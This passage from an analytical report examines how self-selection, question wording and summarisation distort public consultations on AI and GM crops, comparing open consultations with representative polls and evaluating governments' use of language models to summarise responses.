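This doesn't prove that the centre steered the members. An outside association, Demoscan, designed and led the discussions, and members rated the EPFL team's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 on average. In the survey beforehand, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, so some members probably favoured public research already, though trusting universities is different from wanting to give them more money. An introduction from someone whose employer had nothing to gain would have made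 the proposal more convincing.

The choice of speakers was controversial in Snohomish too. Members heard from university professors, a former prime minister of Norway and the head of Civic Marketplace, a company that works with local governments on purchasing. They did not hear from county employees, and several members questioned this because they were writing rules for those employees. The county said it kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence. That is a reasonable aim, but the staff could have explained how they used the AI tools that members found on the county's list, including one that helps emergency call handlers decide what to ask.

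Some members also wanted more time to discuss the environmental effects of data centres. Youngblood replied that facilitators had to concentrate on what the county directly controls. The dissatisfied members wrote their own list of environmental recommendations. After some negotiation, the organisers agreed to add it as an appendix, whereas participants in a poll have no comparable way to add a subject.

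The question an assembly is asked may affect its recommendations even more than the speakers do. The German members were asked how AI could *support* older people, and they recommended chatbots and robots. The Americans considered the broader question of how the county should use AI, and they concentrated on safeguards. These different recommendations don't show that Germans are keener on AI than Americans.

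### Proposals for assemblies on advanced AI

None of these assemblies was specifically about the risks of the most advanced AI. In the forum post *world citizen assembly about ai announcement*, a supporter of a global assembly predicts that AI safety won't come up by default in most assemblies outside a few countries. The Swiss result fits that prediction fairly well. Most survey respondents were very worried about uncontrollable AI when the questionnaire mentioned it, but members who chose their own issues wrote no proposal specifically about it.

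Organisers who want an assembly to judge these risks would therefore probably have to put them on the agenda, and could then be accused of steering the assembly. They could reduce this problem by letting people who disagree about the risks choose the experts jointly and giving members time to reject the question's assumptions.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that companies and countries would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same, and that this trust requires a witness all sides find credible. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign also wants to bring citizen deliberation into international decisions about AI.

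An assembly can answer some questions about advanced AI better than others. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that members are well placed to decide how much risk a society should accept and to review later whether institutions acted legitimately. Diagnosing a technical failure requires specialists, speed and sometimes secrecy, but members could still agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency.

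Recruitment would also be much harder for a global assembly. The Swiss organisers began with a government list of addresses, but no such list covers the world. People in some countries might fear the consequences of criticising their government, and others might not reliably receive an invitation or be able to take several days off work. Organisers could set quotas for each country, but the volunteers from each would still have selected themselves.

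## The same question put by different methods

Researchers can measure self-selection directly by putting a consultation's questions to people recruited another way. They have rarely done this for AI, and the clearest test comes from an earlier British debate about genetically modified (GM) crops.

### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003 the UK government sponsored a six-week public debate called GM Nation? before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. People held several hundred local meetings, and anyone could fill in a feedback form on paper or online. The form had 13 statements to agree or disagree with and two open questions. The official report, excerpted in GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), records 36,557 completed forms. Of these respondents, 8% were happy with the idea of eating GM food and 86% were not.

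A team of independent evaluators commissioned the polling company MORI to find out whether the public agreed. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, interviewers visited a quota sample of 1,363 people aged 15 and over at home, starting the day after the debate ended. They found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, 39% did neither, and 11% didn't know or gave no answer.

A quota sample can be biased too, but MORI's interviewers reached many people who would never have asked for a form. In the survey, 45% said they would like to be personally consulted about GM food policy, although fewer than one adult in a thousand had returned a form.

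*Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared answers on the forms with answers to equivalent questions in the survey. The table compares some of the published results. The questions are worded similarly in the first two rows and less similarly in the others.

| Subject | Feedback forms | MORI survey |
|---|---|---|
| We know too little about long-term effects on health | 93% agreed, 5% disagreed | 85% agreed |
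| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% agreed, 75% disagreed | 56% agreed |
| Cheaper food for consumers (forms); benefits for consumers (survey) | 14% agreed, 70% disagreed | 45% agreed |
| Less pesticide and fertiliser (forms); benefits for the environment (survey) | 14% agreed, 71% disagreed | 44% agreed |
| Confidence in regulation of GM crops (forms) or GM food (survey) | 7% confident, 87% not | 19% confident, 55% not |
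| Happy to eat GM food (forms); find GM food acceptable (survey) | 8% yes, 86% no | 27% yes, 40% no |

The form responses were close to the survey results on health but far from them on developing countries, where three-quarters of form respondents rejected a benefit that most of the public accepted. The same people had answered both questions. If the survey figures are correct, the form responses had an effective sample size of about 20 on health and about 1 on developing countries.

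This is probably because committed opponents and the wider public shared the same worry about health, so it mattered little who replied. But they disagreed about whether GM crops might also do some good. The response-ratio formula implies that people who didn't accept the benefit to developing countries were eight or nine times as likely to return a form as people who did. For the health statement, a ratio of just over two explains the difference. An official who had measured the bias on one question therefore could not have used it to correct the other.

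Template responses don't seem to have caused the problem. The organisers read 200 randomly chosen answers to an open question and found only three with identical text. Campaigning may still have affected who took part. CropGen, a lobby group funded by the biotechnology industry, complained that openly anti-GM organisations had arranged and chaired many of the meetings.

Weighting would not have helped much either. The South West of England supplied 22% of the forms but had only 8% of the population, and few respondents were under 20. But according to the official report, every group of respondents was broadly negative about every GM issue. If every age group and region rejected the idea that GM would benefit developing countries, weighting them differently would not have reversed the result.

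### People without a firm view

One explanation for the gap is that people with no firm view did not take part. In the survey, 56% agreed that they had mixed feelings about GM food, and such people have little reason to fill in a form. If this were the whole explanation, the two sources would match once undecided people were excluded.

The survey and the form gave different results, even among people who took a side. Of those people, 73% of survey respondents opposed GM food (36 out of 49), while 91% of form respondents were unhappy with the idea of eating it. The gap on regulation is similar. Leaving out people with no opinion or a neutral one, 26% of survey respondents were confident in regulation, compared with 7% of form respondents. Self-selection had therefore removed most of the undecided and also favoured opponents over supporters. The questions differ a little, but probably not enough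 to account for gaps of nearly 20 points.

Pidgeon and colleagues concluded that British opinion on GM farming was fragmented, with considerable ambivalence alongside outright opposition. Nick Pidgeon, who directed the research consortium, said in FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* that the survey broadly matched several of the debate's main conclusions, including widespread concern about risks and a desire for independent regulation. But he said outright opposition was probably lower than many of the debate's findings indicated.

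### What the discussion groups found

The organisers had run their own check with ten discussion groups, which excluded anyone with significant knowledge of the GM controversy or involvement in it. Each group met twice, about two weeks apart. The Open University's *The GM Nation? debate* reports that the group members shared many of the form respondents' views but were less certain of them. The group members wanted to delay GM crops, whereas just over half of the form respondents wanted none grown in the UK under any circumstances. They were also more willing to see potential benefits, such as new or cheaper medicines.

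Over the two weeks, members grew more worried about the risks, especially to long-term health. They also became more convinced that GM could have medical benefits. Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against GM crops, emphasised the growing worry and presented the groups as a test of whether a "silent majority" held different views.

If learning about GM makes people more worried, that could explain some of the gap between the forms and the survey. Many people who filled in the forms had read the booklet, visited the website or gone to a meeting, while most people MORI interviewed had probably done none of these.

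The forms contain some evidence that the effect was small. About 28% of respondents had attended meetings on GM before the debate began, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the 69% who hadn't. About 22% of respondents had not used the debate's materials or attended its meetings, and had apparently received the form from someone else. Their views were also much the same. If learning had produced most of the opposition, these people should have been noticeably more favourable to GM. The comparison isn't conclusive, because even they had cared enough to complete a form, and they may have learned about GM elsewhere.

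The groups can't establish whether the general public was a completely different audience from an activist minority, although the official report used them to argue that it was not. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend challenged that argument in a letter to *Nature*, and the organisers afterwards put more emphasis on how members' views had changed. Ten small groups are too few to measure national opinion, and excluding everyone involved in the controversy made them unrepresentative in the opposite way from the forms. The organisers also had no comparison groups that met without learning anything.

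### Falling opposition during 2003

The forms and the survey also date from slightly different times. In MORI's polls, opposition to GM food fell from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in late June and 36% in the survey after the debate. Support barely moved, from 14% to 13%, while the share who neither supported nor opposed GM food rose from 25% to 39%.

Opposition may therefore have been about 10 points higher when people filled in forms in June than at the time of the later survey. This could explain a modest part of the gap, but hardly a difference of 43 points on developing countries. The questionnaire may also explain part of the fall in opposition. The February and June figures came from MORI's regular surveys on the environment, while respondents to the later survey answered several questions about GM food before being asked whether they supported it.

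Self-selection remains the best explanation for most of the difference between the forms and the survey. Pidgeon and colleagues recommend including a representative survey whenever a public debate is meant to measure wider attitudes to a risk.

### The British consultation on AI and copyright

The British government published no such survey alongside its 2024–25 consultation on AI and copyright. The consultation offered four options, and the UK government reported these results for the 10,112 online responses:

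| Option | Share of online responses |
|---|---|
| "Strengthen copyright requiring licensing in all cases" | 88% |
| Leave copyright law as it is | 7% |
| An exception for data mining, with a right for owners to opt out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| A broad exception for data mining, with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

("Data mining" here means using software to analyse large amounts of material, including to train AI models. An exception would let developers do this without permission.)

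These percentages leave out about 1,400 emailed responses, although Broadcast's *Almost nine in 10 respondents advocate for rights protections on tech* gives the 88% as a share of all 11,500 respondents. When officials later added the preferences they could find in the emails, support for licences in all cases fell to 81%, support for the existing law rose to 10%, and support for the government's option stayed at 3%.

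If the later percentages are shares of all 11,520 responses, the emails must have differed greatly from the online forms. Allowing for rounding, between about a quarter and two-fifths of the emails favoured requiring licences in all cases, and a similar share favoured the existing law. Many of the rest evidently stated no preference. The online form showed respondents the list of options, which people writing an email could ignore.

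The two most popular options were also more similar than they appear. According to the UK government, many respondents who chose stronger copyright were content with existing law and mainly wanted better enforcement, supported by transparency rules. The 88% figure therefore overstates the demand for stricter copyright law. It is safer to say that about nine in ten respondents chose an option without a new exception for AI developers.

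Template responses, which made up more than 3,000 of the roughly 11,500, inflated this majority only slightly. Even if 3,000 of them came through the online form and all backed licences in all cases, removing them would leave that option with about 5,900 of the remaining 7,100 online responses, or 83%. The government also describes the template responses as "just under a third" of the total, so there may have been as many as 3,800. Removing that many would still leave 81%.

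This calculation removes only people who used the supplied text. A campaign may also have prompted many others to respond in their own words, and nobody can identify them from the record. The calculation also does not make the remaining respondents more typical of the public, since many of them worked in the creative industries.

### Two polls with different sponsors

Two organisations with opposing interests have commissioned polls on related questions. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which publishes books and journals, commissioned a YouGov survey of 2,221 adults. InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* reports that 67% backed making companies pay for content creators' work they had used, and 9% said companies should not have to pay. The remaining 24% gave neither answer.

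CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, reports a very different poll result in *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026). Its pollster, Freshwater Strategy, found that British voters supported letting AI models learn from "publicly available online content", including news articles and images. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 14 percentage points.

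| | Open consultation | YouGov poll | Freshwater poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | UK government | A publisher | A technology trade association |
| Respondents | Anyone who chose to respond | Members of an opt-in panel | British voters |
| What they judged | Four options for copyright law | Making companies pay for creators' content | Letting AI models learn from public online content |
| Result | 88% for licences in all cases, 3% for the government's option | 67% for, 9% against | Supporters 14 points ahead |

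Both sponsors had a reason to want the result they announced. Mandy Hill, the managing director of Cambridge University Press, is also president of the Publishers Association, which supported stronger copyright in the consultation. On the other side, Freshwater Strategy lists a policy brief by its UK manager, Matthew Lesh, called "Why Copyright Reform Can't Wait". A sponsor can get the answer it wants by choosing what to ask, so these interests don't mean that either pollster falsified anything.

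The two results are also compatible. Cambridge University Press' *Public back firms paying for content to train AI models* says its poll was about creators' "online content", so both polls covered much the same material. Someone could easily believe both that AI models should be allowed to learn from public web pages and that the companies should pay the people who wrote them. The words "learn" and "publicly available" make training sound like reading, while "pay" and "content creators" make people think of someone's income.

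The Freshwater result also depends heavily on how many AI users the sample contained. CCIA reports that 68% of voters used AI assistants, and that among these users supporters were ahead by 37 points. For the lead among all voters to be only 14 points, opponents must have been ahead by about 35 points among the 32% who didn't use AI:

(14 − 0.68 × 37) / 0.32 ≈ −35

The overall lead would have been about 7 points with 58% AI users instead of 68%, and would have disappeared with just under half. A poll that recruited slightly too many people who are comfortable with technology could therefore report much more support than there is.

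CCIA expects the case for reform to strengthen as more people use AI. This would follow if using AI makes people more favourable to it, but perhaps people who already liked AI started using it first. In that case, new users may keep their existing doubts.

### Two ways to reach 88%

Among people in the YouGov poll who chose a side, 67 out of 76, or 88%, wanted companies to pay, the same figure as in the consultation. One interpretation is that the consultation correctly showed the direction of public opinion and roughly the balance among people with a view, but understated how many people had no view. About a quarter of the YouGov sample took neither side, while only 1.5% of the consultation's online respondents gave no preference.

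If everyone in the YouGov poll who gave neither answer had opposed payment, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by 67% to 33%. But the strength of opinion matters to a minister, because a quarter of the public might later be persuaded either way, and the consultation included almost no undecided respondents.

The match at 88% is only suggestive, however, because the questions differ. A person can support payment without wanting to require a licence in all cases. India's government, for example, has proposed a compulsory blanket licence, under which developers would pay but copyright owners could not refuse. Someone who favours that system would answer yes to YouGov's question but might not choose the consultation's first option, which would let owners refuse. The British government's opt-out could also lead to payment, since owners who opted out could charge for a licence.

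Matching numbers also don't prove that self-selection had no effect on the balance between the two sides. It probably had some effect, given how many respondents earned their living from creative work. Suppose that only 60% of adults with a view would choose licences in all cases from the four options. If those adults were about five times as likely to respond as other adults with a view, the consultation would have reported 88%. The numbers could match because the wording of the YouGov question and the self-selection in the consultation each raised measured support by a similar amount.

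GM Nation? gives another reason for caution. There the questions were closer, and leaving out the undecided still didn't make the two sources agree.

In the Freshwater poll, by contrast, supporters of letting AI learn from public content outnumbered opponents by 14 points. Only 3.5% of online respondents to the consultation chose either of the options that would have created an exception for data mining. If the poll's wording is the fairer test, the consultation got the direction of public opinion wrong. For self-selection alone to explain the gap, opponents would have to be about 36 times as likely to respond as supporters (assuming that everyone had a view). That isn't impossible, but the difference in wording probably explains much of the gap.

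The YouGov question seems somewhat closer to the subject of the consultation, because the dispute was largely over permission and payment. Freshwater's question, as CCIA reports it, mentions neither. But a voter who had just heard a full case for each option might not agree with either poll.

### Other comparisons on AI

Most other comparisons on AI are between different polls, or between polls and deliberative events, and don't include an open consultation. Their results agree more often on which way opinion leans than on how far. The American polls on the pace of AI all found that a majority thought it was moving too fast, but the share was 7 or 8 points higher in YouGov's opt-in panel than in the two randomly recruited panels. The questions differed slightly, so the type of panel may not explain the whole gap.

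The review by Field Reid and colleagues also found fairly consistent attitudes across methods, but agreement is easier to find on broad attitudes. Similarly, committed opponents and the general public agreed about the health risks of GM food but disagreed about its benefits.

The results of the Swiss citizens' assembly and its recruitment survey cannot be compared as percentages, because assembly members wrote proposals while survey respondents ticked boxes.

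Clear reversals are rarer. In Meta's 2023 forum, Americans' average rating for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell from just above the midpoint to below it. But the average in the control group, which did not deliberate, also crossed the midpoint. When opinion starts this close to the midpoint, a small shift can reverse its direction, which makes the change seem larger than it is.

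A British study of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a very small scale, shows how much results can depend on who is able to answer. *Perceptions and Public Policy* (Pidgeon, 2004) summarises a survey of 1,005 people for the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Only 19% had heard of nanotechnology and could give any definition of it. Of the 172 people whose views the survey reports, 68% expected it to improve life and 4% expected it to make things worse.

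Participants in workshops held a month earlier were also enthusiastic about possible benefits, but they worried about long-term uncertainties, about "messing with the building blocks of nature", and about whom they could trust to control the technology. An official who saw only the 68% would have missed these worries and might not have noticed that the figure was based on the answers of fewer than a fifth of the people surveyed. Polls on technical questions about AI could mislead in the same way if they report only the answers of people who say they understand the subject.

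### Selection, wording, timing and learning

Two results on the same subject can differ because different people answered, the questions differed, opinion changed in between, or one group had learned more. To isolate one of these causes, a researcher has to hold the other three constant.

| Cause | Comparison that isolates it | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The same question at the same time to people recruited in different ways | GM Nation? forms and the MORI survey, though some wording differed |
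| Wording | Different versions of a question put to random halves of one sample | None for the British copyright options |
| Timing | The same question to similar samples at different dates | YouGov's repeated question on training data |
| Learning | The same people before and after they learn, with a control group | Deliberative polls |

Timing is probably the least important cause in the copyright case. Two months before the consultation opened, YouGov asked 5,406 British adults about the automatic collection of publishers' and artists' work to train AI models (*Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content*, 2024). It put the same question to 9,816 adults in March 2026, a month after CCIA published its poll (YouGov, 2026). The most popular of the five answers got 44% both times, and no other answer changed by more than 4 percentage points. A change in public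 opinion is therefore unlikely to explain why the consultation and the Freshwater poll point in opposite directions.

The effect of learning is harder to judge. Consultation respondents could read a long paper on the options, and many knew the subject from their work, while poll respondents may have been thinking about it for the first time. Deliberation on AI has usually changed average ratings little, but Taiwanese support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell sharply. Support for copyright licensing could fall too, since a rule that sounds fair in one sentence has drawbacks that people discover only when they look into it. No one has run a deliberative poll with a control group on the four British options, so the size and direction of any change are unknown.

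That leaves selection and wording, which the existing copyright polls can't separate because each pollster recruited a different group of people than the consultation drew and asked them a different question.

The government could have separated the effects of selection, question wording and learning about the issue cheaply while the consultation was open. It could have put its own four options to a random sample, with "don't know" as a fifth answer. Any difference between the sample's answers and the consultation's would have been mostly due to selection. It could also have asked a second random sample the publisher's question about payment, and a third the trade association's question about learning from public content. With 1,000 people in each sample, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 or 5 percentage points between any two. To measure how learning about the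 issue changed people's answers, researchers could then have given a random half of the first sample a balanced briefing and asked the whole sample the same question again.

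## How governments read and use the responses

A skewed set of responses harms policy only if officials act on it. Before they can, somebody has to summarize thousands of answers in a few pages for a minister. The British and Canadian governments did this in very different ways.

### People and language models as readers

The UK government's team of about 80 readers sorted the responses on copyright by theme without using AI, and ran checks to keep their interpretations consistent. Sorting by theme also showed which views went together. For example, people who wanted licensing often also wanted AI developers to be more open about their training data.

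*Sifting replies to UK consultation on AI and copyright* (Hersey, 2025) reported that, while the sifting was under way, a government spokesperson said officials felt AI tools might not be appropriate for it. The replies included artists' objections to AI.

For its consultation on a national AI strategy, Canada's ISED used a commercial survey tool and its own system built on four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models sorted the answers into themes and subthemes, and people reviewed the results at several stages. ISED drafted its summary from the output, sometimes copying it word for word. It published the summary on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026).

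| | UK, copyright | Canada, AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Who sorted the responses | About 80 officials and analysts | Four language models, with human review |
| Time from closing to first results | Almost ten months | Three months |
| Support for each position | Percentages for each option | No counts |
| The responses themselves | Selected quotations in the final report | A public dataset |
| Accuracy of the sorting | Consistency checks, with no figure | "At least a 90% success rate" |

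The British percentages show how little support the government's preferred option had, and let readers estimate how much template responses could have changed the result. But readers can't check how officials interpreted the written answers, and "many respondents" in the final report could mean a few dozen people or a few thousand.

Canada's summary gives no numbers for any view, but anyone can download the responses and count the views themselves, as BetaKit did. Nobody outside ISED can repeat its analysis, because it hasn't published the prompts it gave the models. When BetaKit asked how ISED had weighted the responses, an ISED spokesperson pointed to the summary and the data file.

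ISED could have published counts even though it used AI. Its 26 questions were all open-ended, so it had no multiple-choice answers to add up, but its models assigned the answers to categories that it could have counted. Publishing the raw responses was still an improvement. Aaronson and Moreno had noted in 2025 that Canada withheld comments for privacy reasons. Scassa argues that immediate publication should become standard because it spares critics a long wait for access to information.

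ISED does not explain how it measured the 90% success rate. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show that the models categorized uncommon views correctly. If a view appeared in 5% of the 64,600 answers, or about 3,200, the models could put every one of those answers in the wrong category and still reach a 95% success rate.

A summary can also hide disagreement through its wording. ISED used the same method on 32 reports from its expert task force. For *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) ran those reports through ChatGPT and Perplexity and compared the results with ISED's account. Some experts wanted to regulate quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and hurt Canadian firms. Geist found that ISED's summary had turned this disagreement into a settled consensus about trust. His comparison also relied on summaries written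 by models, so different prompts could explain some of the gap, but anyone can check the expert reports, which are public.

Scassa noticed something similar in ISED's account of the public responses. The main text reports that respondents called for "strict regulation" and penalties, while the conclusion emphasises certification, audits and AI literacy, which Scassa calls "a rather convenient consensus". The conclusion does mention strict liability laws, and ISED warns that it isn't a detailed account, but a busy minister may read only the conclusion.

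### Tests of language models on public comments

At least seven American federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compiled 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies. To test how well language models could represent what people say, they asked models how 558 sets of proposed rules should change and compared the answers with the real comments.

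Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a claim made by a person. About 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims were procedural, compared with 16% of people's. Arguments from values made up 27% of people's claims but 4.5% of GPT-5 mini's, and arguments from personal experience made up 5.8% of people's and 0.8% of GPT-5 mini's. Outright opposition to the proposal appeared in 30% of people's claims and 5% of the models'. Telling a model to write as a labour union changed the position in its response much more than the arguments.

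Spangher and colleagues expect the same habits to affect summaries, and warn that a model summarising 100,000 comments could give an agency what a typical lawyer would have said. But they tested models on writing comments, which is harder in one respect than summarising them, because a model given an illustrator's account doesn't have to predict what illustrators think. Giving GPT-5 evidence from comments on other rules raised its share of matching claims from 18% to 25%, which suggests that information helps. The models tested were also well behind today's best, though Canada's system included GPT-5 nano, a smaller relative of GPT-5 mini.

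Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 comments on a 2016 American proposal about which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps. The models distinguished supporters from opponents with an average accuracy of 93–96% on 150 comments that the researchers had labelled. But when each model described the main argument in its own words, all four arrived at the same theme for only 1.4% of comments, and they produced three or four different themes for 78%.

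Some of these differences are harmless. When a convenience-store worker warned that the rule would make perishable food go to waste, the models labeled the main argument "small store burden", "inventory waste" and, in two cases, "small business impact", all of which are reasonable. The researchers also ran a stricter test in which every model had to choose from the same 17 categories, drawn up by nutrition experts. All four models agreed on 30% of comments, and their accuracy on themes ranged from 41% to 70%. An agency could therefore choose a model because it accurately identifies supporters and opponents, and still get a very different list of concerns than another model would produce.

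People disagree about themes as well. In a smaller exercise with 40 comments, a human reader revised 21 labels after seeing the models' suggestions. Britain's 80 readers may have sorted similar answers differently, and the UK government described its checks without reporting how often the readers agreed.

### How a summary adds a second bias

Self-selection affects which views reach the government, and a summary then affects which of those views reach the minister. The two effects multiply. If a summary picks up points of one kind *s* times as often as other points, then

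odds in the summary = odds in the population × response ratio × *s*

Suppose 10% of adults have lost work because of AI, and they are half as likely as other adults to respond to a consultation. They would make up about 5% of respondents. Suppose also that each respondent makes one point, and that the summary includes personal accounts an eighth as often as other points, which is roughly the gap between GPT-5 mini and people in DOCKET. Accounts of losing work would make up about 0.7% of the points in the summary, which is probably too few for the summary to mention them.

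Bias in how responses are summarised can also offset bias in who responds. A summary that plays down an organised campaign may, by chance, be closer to public opinion than the original responses.

Bias from summarising is much easier to detect than self-selection bias. Anyone who has the responses can read a few hundred at random and compare them with the summary, but this won't reveal the views of people who never responded.

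### Whether responses change decisions

Responses on AI seem to have affected policy most clearly in the British copyright consultation. In March 2026 the UK government stopped favouring a copyright exception with an opt-out, citing "strong views from the consultation", gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and abroad.

When the government published its first count in December, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex called on ministers to abandon the proposed AI copyright exception, according to Complete Music Update's *UK government must rule out new AI copyright exception* (2025). Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rights holders and cites the December results as evidence that it succeeded.

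The count was probably not the only reason for the change. Parliament had debated the subject while the consultation was open and had then required the government to report on it. Several AI developers also opposed the opt-out, but for almost the opposite reason to the artists, because they expected it to leave the exception with little practical effect. That objection deserved an answer regardless of how many companies raised it.

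The government also didn't adopt everything that most respondents wanted.

| Subject | What most respondents wanted | What the government proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Exception with an opt-out | Rejection | No longer its preferred option |
| Licences for AI training | A requirement in all cases | No reform until it has more evidence |
| Sources of training data | Disclosure by AI developers | Best practice developed with industry, and possible legislation later |
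| Works created solely by AI | No copyright protection | Removal of the existing protection |

If ministers had treated the consultation as a vote, they would have required licences in all cases. A one-sided response may be better at stopping a proposal than at securing an alternative, although one example can't establish that.

Researchers have studied the influence of comments most closely in American rule-making, where the law requires agencies to consider them. Tran and colleagues summarise a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to make their rules easier to defend legally while keeping control of policy.

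Spangher and colleagues found more signs of influence. When an agency had modified a provision, it used the wording of 11% of the comments linked to the change and paraphrased another 12%. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. These percentages cover only the comments that the researchers' software had matched to changed or added text, not all comments. An agency could also have got the wording elsewhere, such as from a meeting with a company that had also commented.

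The number of comments seems to matter less than their content. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found that mass comments had little measurable influence, and a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. However, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

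An agency that ignores the totals can still be misled by who responds, because different groups raise different concerns. In DOCKET, industry commenters focused on economic issues (63%), law firms on legal ones (67%), and labour unions on safety more than anything else (39%). If unions don't respond to a proposal about AI in warehouses, officials who read every comment will probably still learn too little about accidents.

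These findings may not apply to looser calls for views on AI, which often precede any specific rule. Aaronson and Moreno looked for evidence that Australia, Colombia and the United States had used the responses to their calls. They found little sign that officials had responded to what people told them, and no way for respondents to learn what had happened to their suggestions. Officials may have used some ideas without acknowledging them, but neither respondents nor researchers relying on public documents would be able to tell.

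### Practices that limit the harm

Governments can't remove self-selection from an open call, but they can make its effects easier to see, for example by reporting results for each type of respondent. The UK government described how responses from the creative industries and technology companies differed but did not give percentages for each sector, so readers can't work out how the overall result depended on the mix of respondents.

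ISED also received nearly 300 policy papers and letters outside the online form, and it summarised those from businesses, government bodies and non-governmental organisations separately. Businesses emphasised investment and procurement, while non-governmental organisations wanted public oversight and safeguards for marginalised groups. A single summary could easily have obscured that difference. ISED did not summarise the 11,300 responses to its main consultation by respondent type, although it had asked respondents for that information.

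Governments also need to count template responses separately. The UK government published their approximate number, but it recorded each one as a separate response and did not publish percentages without them, which would have shown readers that the templates changed the result only slightly. For DOCKET, Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments and analysed a representative from each group. This works well for studying arguments, but a government that used only this method would not record how many people cared enough to send a template.

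Neither government mentions identity checks in its account of how it analysed the responses. The Southern California air agency contacted people named in the CiviClick emails only after its staff became suspicious. Contacting a random sample of respondents after every large consultation would deter fewer people than requiring everyone to prove their identity first. It would detect false submissions but not self-selection.

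A random-sample survey with the same questions can reveal self-selection. The MORI survey after GM Nation? is still the closest real example. Publishing both results together would also make the consultation harder to misread. If the government had printed a figure for the public next to the 3% of respondents, TechRadar would have found it harder to present that figure as 3% of the public.
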